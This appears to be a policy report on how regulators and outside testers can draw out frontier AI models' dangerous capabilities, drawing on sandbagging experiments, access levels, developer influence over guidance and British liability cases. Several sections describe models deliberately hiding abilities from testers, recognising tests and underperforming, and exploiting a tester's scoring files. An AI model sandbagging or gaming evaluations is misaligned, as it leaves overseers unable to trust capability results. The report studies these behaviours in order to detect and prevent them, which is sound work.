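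A more realistic experiment tested the people as well as the methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four testers five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. The testers did not know how many models did this, or which ones. The researchers were experienced and came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

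The testers first spent 160 person-hours on prompting, reading records and examining signals inside the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were suspicious of all three honest models and confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was hiding its abilities. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

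Elicitation worked much better than detection. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding abilities. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it harder to tell the two groups apart. That would matter much less to a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities than it did to the testers, because the regulator mainly needs a good estimate of what each model can do.

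The demonstration had to come from the same kind of test. Training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, did not work. A tester could therefore do all the basic fine-tuning in METR's minimum and still miss a hidden ability. Further training on METR's development tasks would probably help if those tasks closely resembled the final test. For the most dangerous tasks, though, someone would need the expertise to produce a correct demonstration and a safe place to store it.

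Second, the testers had the right method but ran out of time to use it on every test. They never tried a demonstration on the hacking test, though later analysis suggested that one would have exposed the second model. A checklist that put training on every test first might have produced a better result in the same 240 hours.

We can't estimate the missing detection rate from this experiment. Taylor and colleagues built only ten models, five of them for a practice round, and used one team of testers. They also warn that a model that hid its abilities for reasons of its own might be easier or harder to unlock than theirs.

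### Models that recognise tests or cheat

Deliberate concealment by ordinary models may become a practical problem for testers. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that frontier models can sometimes recognise a test and underperform to resemble a weaker model. They think basic monitoring would probably catch today's models doing this, but warn that current monitoring is fragile.

Most underperformance has more ordinary causes. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user. METR found this by reading the records, and its guidelines would class it as a spurious failure.

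Reading records is less reliable when a model is imitating a weaker one. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, one honest model kept switching languages and another overused double negatives. These quirks looked suspicious but were harmless, and there were few signs of the abilities that other models concealed. A regulator should therefore require testers to read failed runs, but should not treat the absence of anything odd as evidence that the model showed its full ability.

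Cheating causes errors in the other direction. METR used an AI model to search all its runs for cheating, and a person then reviewed the ones it flagged. In a test for dangerous abilities, removing every run that involved cheating would be a mistake. If the model in the invented hacking test finds the password in the tester's scoring files without breaking into the target machine, it has still found and exploited a weakness in the tester's own system, and the testers ought to report that.

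### What outside testers can do

A tester can follow the guidance only as far as the developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what a tester may do with the model, what the company reveals about it, and how long the tester has. It defines three overall levels of access and matches each to a standard of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

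| Access level | What a tester can do with the model | EU standard it matches, in their view | Can the tester do METR's fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Ask questions, read answers and reasoning, switch off filters and use versions trained without refusals | Best practice | No |
| 2, grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on the tester's own examples and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | State of the art | Yes |
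| 3, white-box | Also examine and change the signals inside the model, and design new training methods for it | More innovative | Yes |

An outside tester at the first level can still do much of what METR recommends. A model version without refusals removes one common spurious failure, and the tester can improve the scaffold and prompts. The lack of fine-tuning may matter little for general skills such as tool use, because the developer has usually trained the model in these already. In METR's 2024 experiment, that training accounted for most of the gain.

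Being able to fine-tune a model matters much more if it may be hiding capabilities, since fine-tuning was the most dependable method in both *The Elicitation Game* and Taylor and colleagues' experiment. Under Charnock and colleagues' reading of the EU code, a company could give outsiders the minimum access without letting them fine-tune the model. The company would have to use state-of-the-art elicitation in its own tests, but nobody outside could fully check the results.

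Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide the second level of access now, through controlled connections that keep the weights on the company's computers. Some companies have offered parts of it before. The main objections are that outsiders might leak trade secrets or ways to get past safeguards, and that supervising them takes staff time. Other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, so these objections justify precautions more than they justify refusing access.

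Testers are also short of time. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with one week would have to skip parts of METR's month-long procedure and should report which parts it skipped.

### The missing trial

No published study appears to compare testers who followed an elicitation guideline with testers who did not. The experiments described above compare techniques, scaffolds or teams, so they show that some recommended steps can work, but not that giving testers a guideline leads to better tests.

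The joint exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are the closest thing to a trial among working testers. The network's *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one in which nine participants, including Kenya, Japan and the UK, tested agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the tests and built the tools for analysing them. This is a reasonable way to develop a shared method, but the exercises had no comparison group working without one.

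A randomised trial could settle the question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects people's performance. They concern users of AI, not testers, but most of the same precautions would apply. A trial of elicitation guidance might work like this:

1. Every team tests the same ordinary model without the guideline, which shows how skilled the team already is.
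2. The organisers randomly choose half the teams to receive the guideline and require them to follow it. The others are told only to get the highest score they can.
3. Every team tests two new models, with the same time, tokens and access. One has a hidden ability and a known full score. The other is a current frontier model.
4. The organisers run each team's final set-up on tasks that no team has seen, without knowing which group the team was in.

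The last step matters because METR lets testers count spurious failures as successes. A guided team might therefore report a higher score without getting the model to do any more, and the organisers would see the difference in their own run. Nobody knows the frontier model's full score, so the organisers could instead use the best result from any team, including a specialist team that kept working after the trial.

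The trial might need only about 40 to 80 teams. Suppose teams' scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, they would need about 46 teams. The trial principles recommend a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 78. If the first test predicted later scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for it would reduce the 78 to about 40.

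Forty teams of three people working for a month would still use ten person-years of skilled labour, in a field that has few skilled testers. A one-week version would take much less labour and would match the time some outside testers get, but it might not be a fair test of a guideline designed for a month's work.

Keeping the groups separate would also be difficult. METR's guidelines have been public since 2024, so experienced testers in the unguided group may already follow much of the advice in them. The organisers could recruit newer testers and ask everyone what they had read. The result would then apply mainly to people entering the field, who are also the most likely to depend on a written standard.

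A regulator should consider the weakest results as well as the average benefit. Suppose both groups recover 80% of the hidden ability on average, but the weakest unguided teams recover 30% and the weakest guided teams recover 65%. The guidance would not have raised the average, but it would be valuable as a minimum standard because it prevented the worst tests. If the weakest guided teams also recovered only 30%, a company could follow the guidance in full and still miss most of its model's hidden ability.

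## Could guidance shaped by developers set the testing floor too low?

A minimum standard can prevent the worst tests only if it is set high enough. AI developers have written or informed much of the published guidance, and they have an interest in low scores. A high score for a dangerous ability can delay a release or oblige them to add expensive safeguards. But developers also know more about their models than anyone else, so a regulator would have to judge whether their involvement has improved or weakened the guidance.

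### Developers' influence on each document

The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the companies whose practices it describes. According to its *Our mission* page, its members fund it through fees and have representatives on its board. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues, and says it does not lobby. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them work in policy or public affairs. The Forum's operating revenue rose from $2m in 2024 to $3m in 2025.

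To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of working on safety, and intends to contribute. An independent tester could not meet the first condition. The Forum drew on its members' experts for its first brief on safety evaluations, and planned to include outside comments "where possible".

NIST is a government agency, so developers influence its work less directly. NIST says the practices in AI 800-2 reflect CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. CAISI could learn only from the tests those organisations let it run. The international network then built on AI 800-2, so testers in other countries may have adopted some habits from that partnership.

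The UK AI Security Institute runs on £360m of public money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), an article first published in *The New York Times*. Its roughly 100 staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute.

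Former employees of AI companies probably make better testers, because they have seen how the companies get good results from their models. They may also have absorbed the companies' ideas about how much testing is normal. Access is a more serious problem, because the institute can't require developers to provide models, and developers don't tell it how they train the leading ones. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

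Despite this dependence, the institute has published results that embarrass developers. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But The Star also reports that the institute shows much of its research only to selected companies and parts of government, so outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished findings are harsher.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant number of free tokens from them, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The AI Security Institute is one of its funders, which is another reason not to treat the two bodies' advice as fully independent. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR had never taken payment from a frontier developer for running an evaluation, but that it had to compete with developers for staff.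 Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, sold all her shares in the company to reduce any conflict of interest.

Like the UK institute, METR still needs access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the pilot behind the report. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity. It also removed some details that supported its main claims, and did not mark every removal. Participants saw a draft a week before publication, but METR did not ask for their approval.

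Redwood Research also accepted limits when it investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. It took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation worked. An investigator can report honestly under such an agreement and still leave out what a regulator most needs to know.

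### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also need a developer's employees to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and has not given more specific reasons. Korbak says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter,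 he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company may have good reasons to protect confidential information, and testers sometimes handle material that could help attackers. But the effect on other employees could be similar under either account. METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended partly on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any elicitation techniques. If an employee knows that a model does much better with a certain tool but fears being fired for telling METR, METR may never try it. The three researchers fear that communications about their dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

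### How a testing floor could become fixed

Developers could keep the floor low without any improper pressure on the people who write the guidance. It could happen in four steps:

1. Developers test their models in different ways, and a trade body writes down what they have in common. If every member has to agree, the member that does the least testing has the most influence over the minimum.
2. A regulator with little data of its own recognises the document as good practice.
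3. Any company that meets the standard then has a strong answer to an inspector or a court.
4. Extra testing still costs money but brings little further legal protection, so the more careful companies do less of it. When the trade body next surveys common practice, it finds no reason to raise the minimum.

The first step is already under way, but no regulator has taken the second. The Frontier Model Forum wants to harmonise how companies apply their safety frameworks and support the development of standards, partly to create clear expectations about what counts as adequate. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) draws on its members' consensus to advise NIST on the "zero draft" of a testing standard.

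The incentive in the fourth step is unusually strong for capability testing. A factory owner who buys quieter machines than the law requires at least gets a quieter factory, but a developer that does more elicitation than the law requires will get either the same score or a higher one, and a higher score may oblige it to spend more on safeguards.

The harm this does depends on where the floor is set and how the careful companies respond. Suppose five developers have models identical to the one in the invented hacking test, and each has promised extra safeguards if its model solves 10 of the 20 tasks.

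The five developers allow 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 attempts per task. The developer that allows one attempt has an 88% chance of scoring below the threshold of 10 and releasing the model without the safeguards. The chance is 49% with two attempts, 19% with three, 2% with five and almost zero with ten. On average, about 1.6 of the five developers would release the model without the safeguards.

| Minimum attempts per task | Developers that miss the threshold if the others keep their habits | Developers that miss it if all five do only the minimum |
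|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1.6 | Not applicable |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A minimum of two attempts would be better than no minimum if the more careful developers carried on as before, but worse if they all cut back to two. A minimum of three would be better than none whether or not they cut back to it. People drafting a standard for a real model could not see this difference so easily, because they would not know how often the model solves each task.

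### Baker, Stokes and an ageing noise code

British courts have had to decide how long a company may rely on official guidance as knowledge of a risk improves. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice on noise at work. It set a limit of 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and described this as a maximum acceptable level, not a desirable one. Workers in knitting factories in Nottinghamshire and Derbyshire spent years in noise between 85 and 90 decibels, and some later sued for hearing damage.

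In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the employers by three votes to two. The majority held that an ordinary employer could reasonably rely on the code until the late 1980s, when it became clear that stricter rules were coming. The majority also allowed these employers time to act, so they became liable only from 1 January 1990, when regulations requiring action at 85 decibels came into force. The code had protected them from liability for almost 18 years, although experts had known for much of that time that noise below 90 decibels could harm some people.

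The court held two large employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, liable from 1985, five years earlier than the others, because by about 1983 they had understood the risk better than most of the industry.

That distinction comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* (1968), a High Court case about a tool setter who died of cancer after years of contact with mineral oil. The company's medical officer knew of the danger, but the company had not properly warned its workers or arranged regular examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick held that an employer may follow a recognised practice unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. An employer must also keep reasonably up to date, and may have to take more than the usual precautions if it knows more about the risk than the average employer does.

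Applied to AI, this rule would make it hard for a frontier developer to rely on a low published minimum. Suppose guidance accepts 200,000 tokens per attempt, but the developer's engineers have found that the model solves several more hacking tasks with 50 million. The developer would resemble Courtaulds more than an ordinary knitting firm, and following the guidance might not protect it.

*Baker* also deals directly with guidance that companies have influenced. Lord Dyson, one of the majority, said that following a code is often, but not always, a defence to negligence. He gave three examples of when the defence may fail: heavy lobbying by interested parties has lowered the standard, the whole field has been apathetic, or the code has not kept up with technology and scientific understanding. He found none of these in *Baker*, which suggests that a court would want strong evidence before setting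 aside official guidance.

These cases could have the worrying effect of discouraging thorough elicitation. Courtaulds and Pretty Polly became liable earlier because they knew more, so a developer might avoid running the 50-million-token test because the result could create a duty it would not otherwise have. Swanwick's test limits this tactic because an employer is judged on what it ought to know as well as what it does know. But a court would decide what a company ought to have known partly by looking at published practice. If every developer had agreed to stop at 200,000 tokens, a claimant would have trouble proving that any of them should have gone further.

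The cases also concern compensation after an injury. The knitting workers could prove how loud their factories had been and, eventually, what the noise had done to them. A regulator of AI testing would have to act before anyone had used the model in an attack, and the developer would hold the evidence of what it knew.

### Fire guidance before Grenfell

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry shows that official guidance can fail even when the government owns it. A fire at the London tower block killed 72 people in June 2017, after combustible cladding helped it spread up the outside of the building. In its final report, published in September 2024, the inquiry blamed the disaster on decades of failure by the government and the construction industry to look carefully at the danger of combustible materials in the outer walls of tall residential buildings.

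The relevant guidance was Approved Document B, which explains how to meet the fire-safety requirements of the Building Regulations. Its legal status is similar to that of an HSE approved code. Under the Building Act 1984, builders can use the fact that they followed it as evidence against liability, and failing to follow it can count as evidence of a breach.

The guidance allowed products rated Class 0 on the outer surfaces of tall buildings. The rating was based on small-scale tests of how a product's surface burns, which gave little indication of how a whole wall would burn. In 2001, large-scale tests for the government showed that aluminium panels with a polyethylene core could burn violently, even though they could achieve Class 0. The government did not publish the results or tighten the guidance. In 2013, a coroner investigating the fatal Lakanal House fire recommended a review of the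 guidance, but the government had not completed one by the time of the Grenfell fire.

The inquiry also found that people in the industry treated the guidance as a definitive statement of what the law required. It recommended that each section include a warning that following the guidance does not guarantee compliance with the regulations.

Some manufacturers made matters worse by manipulating fire tests and misleading their customers about the results. Many of these tests were run by the Building Research Establishment, a privatised government laboratory. The inquiry found that the company sometimes prioritised keeping its customers over doing rigorous work.

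Approved Document B is an imperfect precedent for developers capturing elicitation guidance, because manufacturers did not write it and official neglect was a major reason it lasted so long. A government department can therefore leave a poor standard in place even when no industry body drafted it.

Two features of the case do apply to AI testing. The Class 0 test was easy to specify and enforce, but a product could pass it and still be dangerous on a building. A rule requiring ten attempts with 200,000 tokens each could have the same weakness. The testing laboratory also depended on customers for fees, much as outside testers depend on developers for access to models. METR's ban on company money would have addressed the laboratory's problem, but METR still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

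### The case for involving developers

Guidance written without developers would probably be worse. Their staff know how they trained a model, which tools it learned to use and which prompts get the best results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can complement internal ones but cannot replace them, partly because internal teams know their systems so well. It also notes that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Developers have an obvious interest in that argument, but METR's reliance on OpenAI's assurances suggests that outside assessments cannot replace internal ones.

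The Forum's members have also produced more demanding advice than a theory of capture would predict. In its report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum tells testers to work with the teams that trained the model and find out which elicitation techniques a realistic attacker could use. It recommends keeping versions of the model that seldom refuse dangerous requests, possibly with extra training in the dangerous subject. It also says testers should allow for techniques improving after release, or treat their results as valid for only a limited time.

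The Forum's rule is that testers should put in enough effort to match what relevant attackers would realistically achieve, given their resources and the alternatives available to them. This is close to the EU code's requirement, and a self-interested company looking for an easy standard would not have chosen it.

The rule still leaves developers a lot of discretion, because they decide which attackers are relevant. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model is only a small improvement on the last one, developers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation using earlier assessments. That could save a lot of repetitive work, but the developer would have to decide that the improvement was small before fully eliciting the model's capabilities.

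Industry money has also helped pay for at least one test that showed a developer's own results were incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and philanthropic donors funded the AI Safety Fund, and the Forum lists the Virology Capabilities Test among the projects the fund supported. SecureBio later used that test to find an improvement that did not appear in OpenAI's own results.

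HSE's practice also offers some support for developer involvement, since HSE can recognise guidance written by a trade federation. But HSE decides for itself whether the guidance is sound, using its own inspectors, scientists and decades of accident records. It also consults trade unions, whose members suffer if the standard is too low. A new AI regulator would start with fewer of these advantages, although it could use the AI Security Institute's expertise.

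Defenders of trade guidance can also point out that good practice is only a minimum. In novel or high-hazard cases, a British duty-holder must still ask what more it could do. That duty should stop a developer from assuming that ten attempts are enough. It is a weaker protection when the company, its competitors and the people who wrote the guidance all agree on what is reasonable, because none of them has a reason to propose more attempts.

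A modest floor could still do a lot of good. Some developers have not even published a safety policy, and may test very little. In the five-developer example, even the two-attempt minimum helps if the careful companies keep testing as they do now. They have reasons besides inspections to do so. A company could lose customers and face lawsuits if its model helped someone carry out a serious attack, and the AI Security Institute may publish a higher score than the company's own.

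### What would show that developers had captured the guidance?

One sign that developers had pushed the floor too low would be a draft that became weaker after they objected to it, without a good technical reason. This can be partly checked for AI 800-1, because several organisations published their comments on its first draft.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800-1* (2024) mainly asked NIST to endorse "marginal risk" explicitly, meaning the additional risk compared with what people can already do, and to recognise that publishing details of tests can help attackers or spoil the tests. It did not ask for less elicitation. The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade association, went further and asked NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where it could not give technical guidance on how to carry them out, which would make those practices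 much easier for companies to ignore.

Advocates of stricter safety rules also influenced the text. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes in line with the organisation's earlier feedback, including more detail on timing across a model's life. It is therefore unlikely that developers alone controlled the process.

The second draft deals with the additional risk that a model introduces, which is close to the Forum's preferred approach to marginal risk. This does not prove that the Forum caused the change, since the first draft already told developers to compare a model with the alternatives, and many independent researchers favour that comparison.

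The approach can still suit developers. The first draft's examples of alternatives included other AI models. If each company compares its new model with the best one its competitors have released, each may find only a small increase in risk while total risk grows steadily.

The Forum's suggestion to publish some test prompts and hide the rest is harder to assess. This is a sensible way to protect a test, but secrecy also makes light testing harder to detect. Every model report that Reed and colleagues compared left out elicitation details, yet information such as the number of attempts would seldom help an attacker much.

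Nobody outside NIST can make the same comparison for AI 800-2, because CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received.

The lack of minimum numbers in the guidance may not reflect developers' influence, even though vague advice is convenient for them. The AI Security Institute and METR have much less to gain from light testing, yet the Institute has not published a minimum number of attempts either, and METR's specific rules leave testers plenty of discretion. They have probably avoided a single number because the right one varies with the model and the task.

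It is easier to show that the guidance has been neglected than that developers have captured it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists several new documents from 2026, including a February report on managing advanced cyber risks, but no new edition of the April 2025 report on capability assessments. Other bodies have also been slow to revise their elicitation guidance, so the lack of a new edition is not evidence of developer influence. An old standard could still protect companies even if nobody planned it, as with Approved Document B.

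Public evidence shows that developers have many opportunities to influence the guidance, but not that they have used them to reduce the elicitation it requires. The best evidence would be in the companies' internal test plans. If a developer allowed 50 attempts when it wanted to know what its model could do, but supported a minimum of ten in a trade body's draft, a regulator would have good reason to suspect that the published minimum was too low. No developer appears to have published enough of its plans to allow this comparison.

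## How could a regulator use guidance that is not yet mature?

A regulator can recognise part of an elicitation guide. Where the law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, HSE may accept good practice as settling "part or whole" of the comparison between a risk and the sacrifice needed to reduce it. An AI regulator could likewise accept a guide's advice on keeping records and still require the developer to justify the number of attempts.

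Suppose a developer has promised to add extra safeguards if a new model solves half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. Its testers follow the published documents by tuning on separate tasks, giving the model a command line, reading the failed runs and recording their settings. The model scores 30%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. An outside team then works on the same model for two weeks and reaches 55%.

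The regulator should first check the higher score by having the outside team run its set-up on new tasks, in case the team overfitted or the model cheated. If the score is confirmed, the developer should add the safeguards it promised, however careful its own testing was. Whether that testing was adequate is a separate question that depends on how the regulator uses the guidance.

| Use of the guidance | What the regulator could conclude about the developer's testing |
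|---|---|
| Full recognition | It met the standard |
| Recognise only the settled procedures | The developer ran and recorded the test properly, but may not have tried hard enough |
| Treat the guidance as a minimum | It met the minimum, but the developer must still justify stopping at 30% |
| Add an expiry date | It met the standard if the guidance was still in date |
| Set the floor by outcome | It was inadequate, because outsiders crossed the threshold within a set budget |
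| Require disclosure of effort | The records may explain the gap, but do not settle whether the effort was adequate |
| Judge each case until a formal standard exists | Nothing until the regulator has heard from experts |

### Recognising the settled parts

The best procedures for a regulator to recognise early are tuning on separate data, recording settings and searching for faulty set-ups, because testers broadly agree on them and they have remained useful over time. In the invented case, though, inspectors who enforced only these procedures would find nothing to reject.

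People might mistake the regulator's approval of part of the guidance for approval of all of it. Builders treated Approved Document B as a definitive statement of the law, and a developer would be tempted to advertise its 30% as the product of a "recognised method". The regulator could warn that recognition does not cover the amount of effort, but customers and journalists might never read the warning.

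Some procedures also need more work before anyone recognises them. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held by Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Carnegie Mellon University. It concludes that many existing practices are ill-suited to agents that act on their own over time. Keeping full transcripts works for agents too, but a percentage split designed for large question banks may not.

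### A minimum without complete protection

A regulator could count departures from the guidance against a developer without treating compliance as a complete defence. The developer in the invented case would then have to explain why it stopped at 30%. It would have a decent answer if its last three rounds of improvements had added nothing, but not if it had stopped only because it had met the guidance's requirements.

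This leaves developers unsure when they have done enough, and they may respond with defensive paperwork of the kind that has slowed nuclear projects. Some American proposals would reduce the uncertainty with a safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the nonprofit Fathom, describes a scheme in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain trust and "legal clarity". Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI* describes certification as a signal that a company has met a heightened standard of care. A Californian bill for such a scheme did not fully advance in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, which backed the bill, planned to return with a version offering a different type of legal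 protection.

If certification gave complete protection from liability, a developer with a certified score of 30% would stay protected even after outsiders reached 55%. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) favours keeping developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would instead protect the licensed verifiers. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. That might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it also removes a reason to look hard for hidden abilities, so their diligence would depend heavily on the threat of losing the licence.

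A narrower safe harbour would suit elicitation better. The regulator could promise not to penalise the developer for its original test if the developer had followed the guidance in good faith, reported the 55% promptly and added the safeguards. A developer that already knew its budget was too low would get no protection. After *Baker*, companies have some reason to avoid learning too much about their models, and this promise would make it safer for them to learn more.

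### Recognition that expires

Guidance could lose its recognised status after a set period unless the regulator renewed it. The AI Security Institute's trend implies that the hacking tasks models can complete become about 2.4 times longer every six months. A token budget might therefore need review twice a year, while a rule about separate tuning data could last for many years.

A discovery could also trigger a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. The U.S. House bill would give verifiers seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. It would also require officials to revoke a licence if technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete.

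In the invented case, the outside team may have used a scaffold that nobody had built when the developer ran its test. If so, the 30% could have been a reasonable estimate at release but is now out of date. The regulator would require a new test without accusing the developer of breaking the rules.

Expiry dates work only if somebody writes the replacement on time, and the bodies that publish elicitation guidance have seldom revised it. If the replacement is late, inspectors could be left with no standard. To avoid that, the regulator could keep expired guidance as the minimum but end the legal protection it gives developers.

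### Setting the floor by outcome

METR suggests having another team try to beat the score, and the regulator could make this a legal test. An independent team would get a fixed budget, and the developer's testing would fail if the team raised the score too much. The rule wouldn't need to prescribe a scaffold or a number of attempts, and it would stay current as long as the outside team kept up with new elicitation methods.

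The regulator should ask whether the outside team's result changes what the developer has to do, rather than set a fixed limit on how far the team can raise the score, such as 10 percentage points. An increase from 5% to 30% would exceed that limit without affecting the developer's decision, while an increase from 45% to 54% would stay within it even though the model had crossed the threshold.

Chance can also move a score across a threshold. If a model's true success rate is 45%, it has a 41% chance of solving at least half the tasks in a single run of 20. With 100 tasks, the chance is about 18%. A score that narrowly crosses the threshold should therefore lead to more runs before anyone blames the developer. But chance could not plausibly explain a rise from 30% to 55% on 100 tasks.

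The test is only as good as the outside team's elicitation. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and warn that the lowest, which typically takes a few weeks, cannot detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. If a team working at that level had failed to beat 30%, the regulator would have learned fairly little.

At the next level, auditors spend months reproducing a sample of the company's tests. This can expose a company that reported only its best-looking results. But an auditor who exactly reproduced the test in the invented case would get about 30% again, and would confirm only that the developer had run it as described. To check whether the developer tried hard enough, the auditor has to try to get better performance from the model.

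*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that an auditor could run both the company's set-up and a standard one, then report both scores. That would help readers compare companies, although the standard set-up might suit a particular model badly. A third score, from the auditor's best effort, would be the most useful for setting a floor.

Outside teams also need access. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers will not let outsiders examine a model's internal computations because of the risk to trade secrets. The paper proposes secure hardware that would give testers the signals they need without revealing the model's weights. Google DeepMind has begun a related pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Anthropic and the AI Security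 Institute took part in an earlier trial of protected testing, but Brundage and colleagues note that such trials had used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, when a developer refuses access without a good reason. For a capability test, the regulator could presume that the model is above the threshold until the developer allows a proper check.

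Even if an outside team has full access, somebody must decide how long it gets. Two weeks of work by four specialists might match the effort of a small criminal group but not that of a hostile state. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *The Standards Metaphor* that talk of "standards" can obscure important policy decisions about AI, and how long to give the team would be one of them.

### Requiring disclosure

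A regulator could require developers to report how much effort they put into elicitation without setting a minimum. The report would cover the number of attempts, the token limit, the scaffold, the staff time and the methods that failed. Sensitive details would go only to the regulator, as the STREAM reporting standard allows.

Suppose the records in the invented case show that the developer allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the outside team allowed 50 million. The regulator asks the developer to rerun its own scaffold with the higher limit, and the score rises from 30% to 50%. Most of the gap therefore came from the token limit, which anybody could have changed, and only the last five points came from the outside team's better scaffold. The developer could not use cost as an excuse, because attempts at the higher limit cost the AI Security Institute about $10 each on average, so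 one attempt at each of the 100 tasks would have cost about $1,000.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case for publication. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, writes about the risk of losing control of AI and thinks the field lacks the shared facts needed even to discuss safety standards. Cotra argues that publishing evidence would let companies learn from one another, bring in scientists with different incentives, and help outsiders spot evaluators who are too friendly to developers. But METR's report did not include its prompts or code, even though openness was a central aim.

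Disclosure does not oblige anyone to test harder. Similarly, companies have committed to give outside testers access, but access does not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful.

### Waiting for a formal standard

The most cautious option is to judge each case on its facts until a standards body has finished its work. In the invented case, an expert panel could consider the developer's token limit, the date of the new scaffold and the number of people who might misuse the model, and could reach a fairer decision than any general rule would. But other developers would not know what to do until the panel reported, and a panel in the next case might weigh the same facts differently.

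It is also unclear how long a regulator would have to wait for a formal standard or how good it would be. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a contractor's report for NIST, says that AI standards will often trail the products they cover. Lane also finds that there is no shared method for measuring whether developing standards achieves its goals. A formal standard would have more authority than today's guides, but it might not bring out more of a model's ability.

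### When is more testing grossly disproportionate?

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that an audit at the next level costs $1m or more. Suppose the outside team's two weeks cost $300,000. Suppose also that, if the model is over the threshold, the extra safeguards would remove a 1% chance of an attack that does $1bn of damage. The average benefit of the safeguards would then be $10m.

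The work would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test if it had at least a 3% chance of showing that the model was over the threshold. With a tenfold margin for gross disproportion, the developer would have to do the work if that chance were above 0.3%.

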